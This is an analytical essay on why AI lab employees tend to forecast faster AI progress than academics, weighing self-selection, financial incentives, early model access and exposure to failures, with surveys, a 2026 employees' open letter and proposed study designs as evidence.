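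She tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing how the predicted dates were spread. Overoptimism about projects might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction. Job choice would make the AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the wider field. Better knowledge might narrow the range of their dates. All three would produce similar graphs and roughly fitted the data, so she couldn't choose between them. She had only 29 predictions from the two groups of researchers, so a clear answer was unlikely.

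The collection is also limited to people who chose to publish a prediction, and the colleague who sorted them probably knew some of their dates already. AI Impacts also mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics gave similar answers, which is some evidence that choosing AI as a career doesn't have a large effect on predictions. It concludes that job choice probably biases experts' predicted dates by decades, but admits that experts' better knowledge is hard to rule out as an explanation. A review titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats the concern about optimists, but it cites AI Impacts, so it isn't independent support.

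A survey's median forecast can therefore depend on whom the organisers invite. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) lists a survey held at an AGI conference in 2009 and one from 2012 that combined four samples of experts. Grace estimated that changing the mix of AGI and other AI researchers could move the median by about two decades.

Bowman's career fits the job-choice explanation. He criticised underclaiming in 2021, when he was a university researcher, and by 2026 he worked at Anthropic. He evidently thought people underrated the models before he took the job, so the job can't have given him that opinion.

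For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who used to work at one and nine academics. Some of those at the companies made the same point about their colleagues, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies.

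Most of the seven current employees saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. The four former employees had mixed views, which could mean that doubters leave, that people become more doubtful once they lose access to the newest models, or that it's easier to express doubts after leaving. Four people are too few to tell which. The researchers invited 182 people, so the 25 who agreed may have had unusually strong opinions. They also used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts into categories.

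### Money and reputation

Executives at companies that need investors also have a reason to confidently forecast rapid progress. In Field and colleagues' study, a startup founder argued that AI companies would release their best models because they need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

In late 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that industry leaders' forecasts deserve no special trust. Leaders had said for more than a year that larger models would keep getting better. Then news reports described problems with the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and many insiders suddenly said that the field needed something other than larger models. The three took this reversal as evidence that insiders are "not significantly better informed than the rest of us" and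 that their interests shape what they say. They added that universities have as much AI expertise as industry does, and a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked them to support that claim.

The reversal is only weak evidence that insiders know no more than others, since well-informed people also change their minds when they get bad news. Insiders sometimes know important facts early, like the forecaster who had already seen GPT-4's MMLU score. But outsiders can also work out a lot. Narayanan and colleagues thought it was too early to declare the end of scaling, and that letting models compute for longer before answering could bring rapid gains in the short term, which it did.

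80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* agrees that leaders are too optimistic but gives them more credit, because they know the technology best, can see the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that progress will take longer than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. Both assessments fit leaders' missed predictions, such as Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code.

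Narayanan and Kapoor argue that money can't explain every high forecast, because many people in the field are sincere. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from about 2022 in AI as Normal Technology, they blame the field's history and a shared belief that a new problem needs only more training examples. Researchers who persisted with neural networks for decades were repeatedly told that the method couldn't work, and then proved the sceptics wrong. They now tend to dismiss warnings about predicting crime or job performance as the same mistaken scepticism, although such predictions may be a different sort of problem.

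Academics have incentives too, but theirs push forecasts down. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues said academics show they know enough through criticism. Another said anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI ever faster, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A laboratory employee thought talking about such things at a university could lose a research group its funding.

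Field and colleagues promised anonymity, which makes it less likely that the seven employees were simply repeating their companies' publicity. Anonymity doesn't entirely remove the influence of money, because a person who owns shares in an AI company may sincerely come to believe that the company will succeed.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The public list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir copied it on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Two days later, Axios reported a total of more than 1,200 (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma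 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The letter is some evidence against the view that insiders talk up AI only to make money, because a company that cared only about money probably wouldn't want governments to be able to slow it down. But it doesn't rule out the money explanation. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so signing put nobody at odds with those leaders. Saying that a product may become dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and established companies can benefit from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. One OpenAI employee called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed letting companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

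People outside the companies are also concerned about automated AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought together OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark with Hinton, Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

The letter is weak evidence of what the employees forecast. Fortune (2026) calls its wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signers ask for preparation, not for a change of pace now. Someone who gave very rapid progress only a 10% chance could sensibly sign. An Anthropic employee wrote in a comment that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but that automated research could make it so over the next couple of years. We also can't tell from the letter what the employees who didn't sign expect. Nearly half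 of those who did sign work for Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned about safety.

Some of the 70 public comments include forecasts. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that leading laboratories were very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Michael Tontchev, who leads a team at Meta that builds safety tests, expected superhuman AI in three to ten years.

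Two comments from people at Google are better evidence about underestimates. Matthew Rahtz wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that every few months she is surprised again by how fast the technology advances, no matter how often she updates her predictions.

An unbiased forecaster is as likely to be surprised by fast progress as by slow progress, so the chance that eight surprises in a row are all fast is one in 256. Chan's comment therefore suggests that she has repeatedly underestimated progress, though people may remember fast advances better than slow ones, especially when they're explaining why they signed a letter about speed. It doesn't show that her job caused the underestimates, because people with other jobs may have been surprised just as often.

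### Older models and unreleased ones

Some disagreements about AI come from people using different models. In April 2026, Karpathy described a growing gap in understanding of what AI can do. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let it influence their views too much, laughing at mistakes that the best models for paying users no longer made. He thought understanding also varied among people who pay, depending on what they use the models for.

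Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's example of OpenAI's voice mode, which fumbled simple questions in popular videos while the company's most expensive coding agent worked alone for an hour. Willison adds that people naturally expect an AI they can talk with to be the smartest one, but that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked, that model answered that its training data ended in April 2024. Models from that period had time horizons of less than an hour, compared with about 12 hours for the best model in February 2026.

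Laboratory staff, by contrast, can use models before anyone else. Governments have sometimes widened this gap. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. The usual reasons for keeping them private were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up computing power the company could spend on its own research.

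But early access puts laboratory staff only a few months ahead. Suppose they use models three months before the public does, and the time horizon doubles every four months. The staff then see a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the public's. If both groups expect the same doubling time, their forecast dates will differ by three months, far too little to explain gaps of ten or twenty years. Access could explain such gaps only by changing people's estimate of the rate, and METR's estimate for Anthropic, which included unreleased models, was only slightly higher than the company's earlier one.

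Access therefore explains the views of casual users better than it explains the difference in views between laboratory staff and academics. Somebody who doesn't realise that voice mode runs on a two-year-old model may think AI hasn't improved for two years. An academic who pays for the best public model is at most a few months out of date.

### What different jobs show people

Product engineers mostly hear about a model's failures, and evaluators move to harder tests whenever it passes the current ones. Researchers who train models compare each one with its predecessor, so they regularly see how much has changed.

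A former laboratory researcher described this kind of reminder to Field and colleagues. He said people inside the laboratories remember what models were like two and four years ago, and which arguments against further progress turned out to be false. Alex Cloud of Anthropic made a similar comparison when he signed the letter. A year earlier he wrote his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now he gives Claude instructions and it runs the experiments.

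Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on overconfidence suggests that too little contact with failure can raise forecasts. They say engineering products often take five or ten years to get from a successful prototype to the mass market, because unforeseen situations keep coming up in real use. They argue that most machine-learning specialists had avoided this frustration because their methods were mainly used for advertisements and recommendations, where mistakes do little harm. So specialists got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a benchmark. If that's right, the researchers with the highest forecasts may see fewer failures than the engineers who deploy their models, even though the researchers work more closely with the models.

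If this explanation is right, engineers who work with customers should expect slower progress than researchers at the same company do. Field and colleagues can't test this, because all 11 current and former laboratory employees in their study were research scientists. The study included no engineers who work with customers, and the claim about daily failures is mostly about them.

### A worked example

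Simply comparing laboratory employees with academics can't separate these causes. Suppose a group of researchers all work at universities in 2026, and some have joined AI laboratories by 2028. A survey that year asks all of them when AI will be able to do some demanding job. The typical laboratory employee answers 2036 and the typical academic answers 2044. At least three different histories could lead to these answers.

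| What happened | Joiners in 2026 | Joiners in 2028 | Academics in 2026 | Academics in 2028 | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists joined, and the job changed nothing | 2040 | 2036 | 2048 | 2044 | None |
| Typical academics joined, and the job made them expect faster progress | 2048 | 2036 | 2048 | 2044 | 8 years earlier |
| Strong optimists joined, and the job made them expect slower progress | 2037 | 2036 | 2048 | 2044 | 3 years later |

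The people who stayed at universities moved their dates four years earlier, presumably because of news that everybody saw. The joiners would probably have done the same if they had stayed, so the effect of joining is the difference between the two groups' changes. The strong optimists who joined would then have moved from 2037 to 2033, but they moved only to 2036, so the job added three years to their forecast.

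In the last case, working closely with models makes people expect less progress, yet laboratory staff still expect faster progress than academics do. A single survey in 2028 would look the same in all three cases, so the high forecasts of laboratory staff neither refute nor support the claim that working closely with models makes people underestimate progress.

Joining a laboratory also changes a person's pay, access and daily work all at once. Other moves change fewer things.

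| Move | Money at stake | Access to unreleased models | Failures seen in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a university to a laboratory | More | More | Depends on the job |
| From research to customer work in the same laboratory | About the same | About the same | More |
| A university researcher becomes an unpaid outside tester | Same | More | About the same |
| An employee leaves but keeps the company's shares | Much the same | Less | Depends on the new job |

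If people who moved from research to customer work shifted their forecasts later than colleagues who stayed put did, the most likely reason would be the failures they saw every day. Seeing the new models would be the more likely reason if unpaid testers shifted their forecasts earlier compared with similar researchers who had no access.

However, people choose when to move, and someone may join a laboratory because a new model has just convinced them that progress is fast. Their forecast would change at about the same time as their job, and the job would seem to be the cause. Asking for their forecast several times before they move would help, since the new job can't have caused a change that began before it. Choosing the testers at random from a pool of volunteers would be better still.

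Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only how a job changes forecasts. We would have to wait for the outcome to know whether the job made them less accurate. In the example, the laboratory job made the strong optimists' forecasts worse if the AI arrives in 2033, but better if it arrives in 2036. Questions that resolve within a year or two would give an answer sooner.

### The nearest existing data

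*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares the same people's forecasts from 2016 and 2019. In 2019 the team contacted all 352 researchers who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. In 2016 this group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. In 2019 that date moved to 2076. The 14-year change wasn't statistically significant, because the group was small and its forecasts varied widely.

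Researchers newly sampled in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same as the 2058 date from the whole 2016 sample, though the definition was slightly different. But they expected some specific achievements much sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The 50% date for an AI writing a New York Times bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. So researchers who noticed rapid progress on particular tasks didn't necessarily bring their long-range dates forward.

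The 49 people from the study of how opinions change over time are too few to examine job changes. If one in ten had moved between a university and a company in those three years, that would be about five people. The study also ended before GPT-3, when the models that companies and universities used differed much less.

LEAP comes closer in some ways, because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month. But 8% of the panel's experts, roughly 27 people, came from leading laboratories. Even if a tenth of them changed jobs each year, there would be only about three cases a year to study.

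Job titles wouldn't be enough to classify them, either. Dawn Song appears in the July letter as a vice-president at Meta and in Chan and colleagues' September paper as a Berkeley academic. LEAP could ask its existing panel members each year which models they use and for how many hours, whether they see them before release, and how much of their income depends on an AI company.
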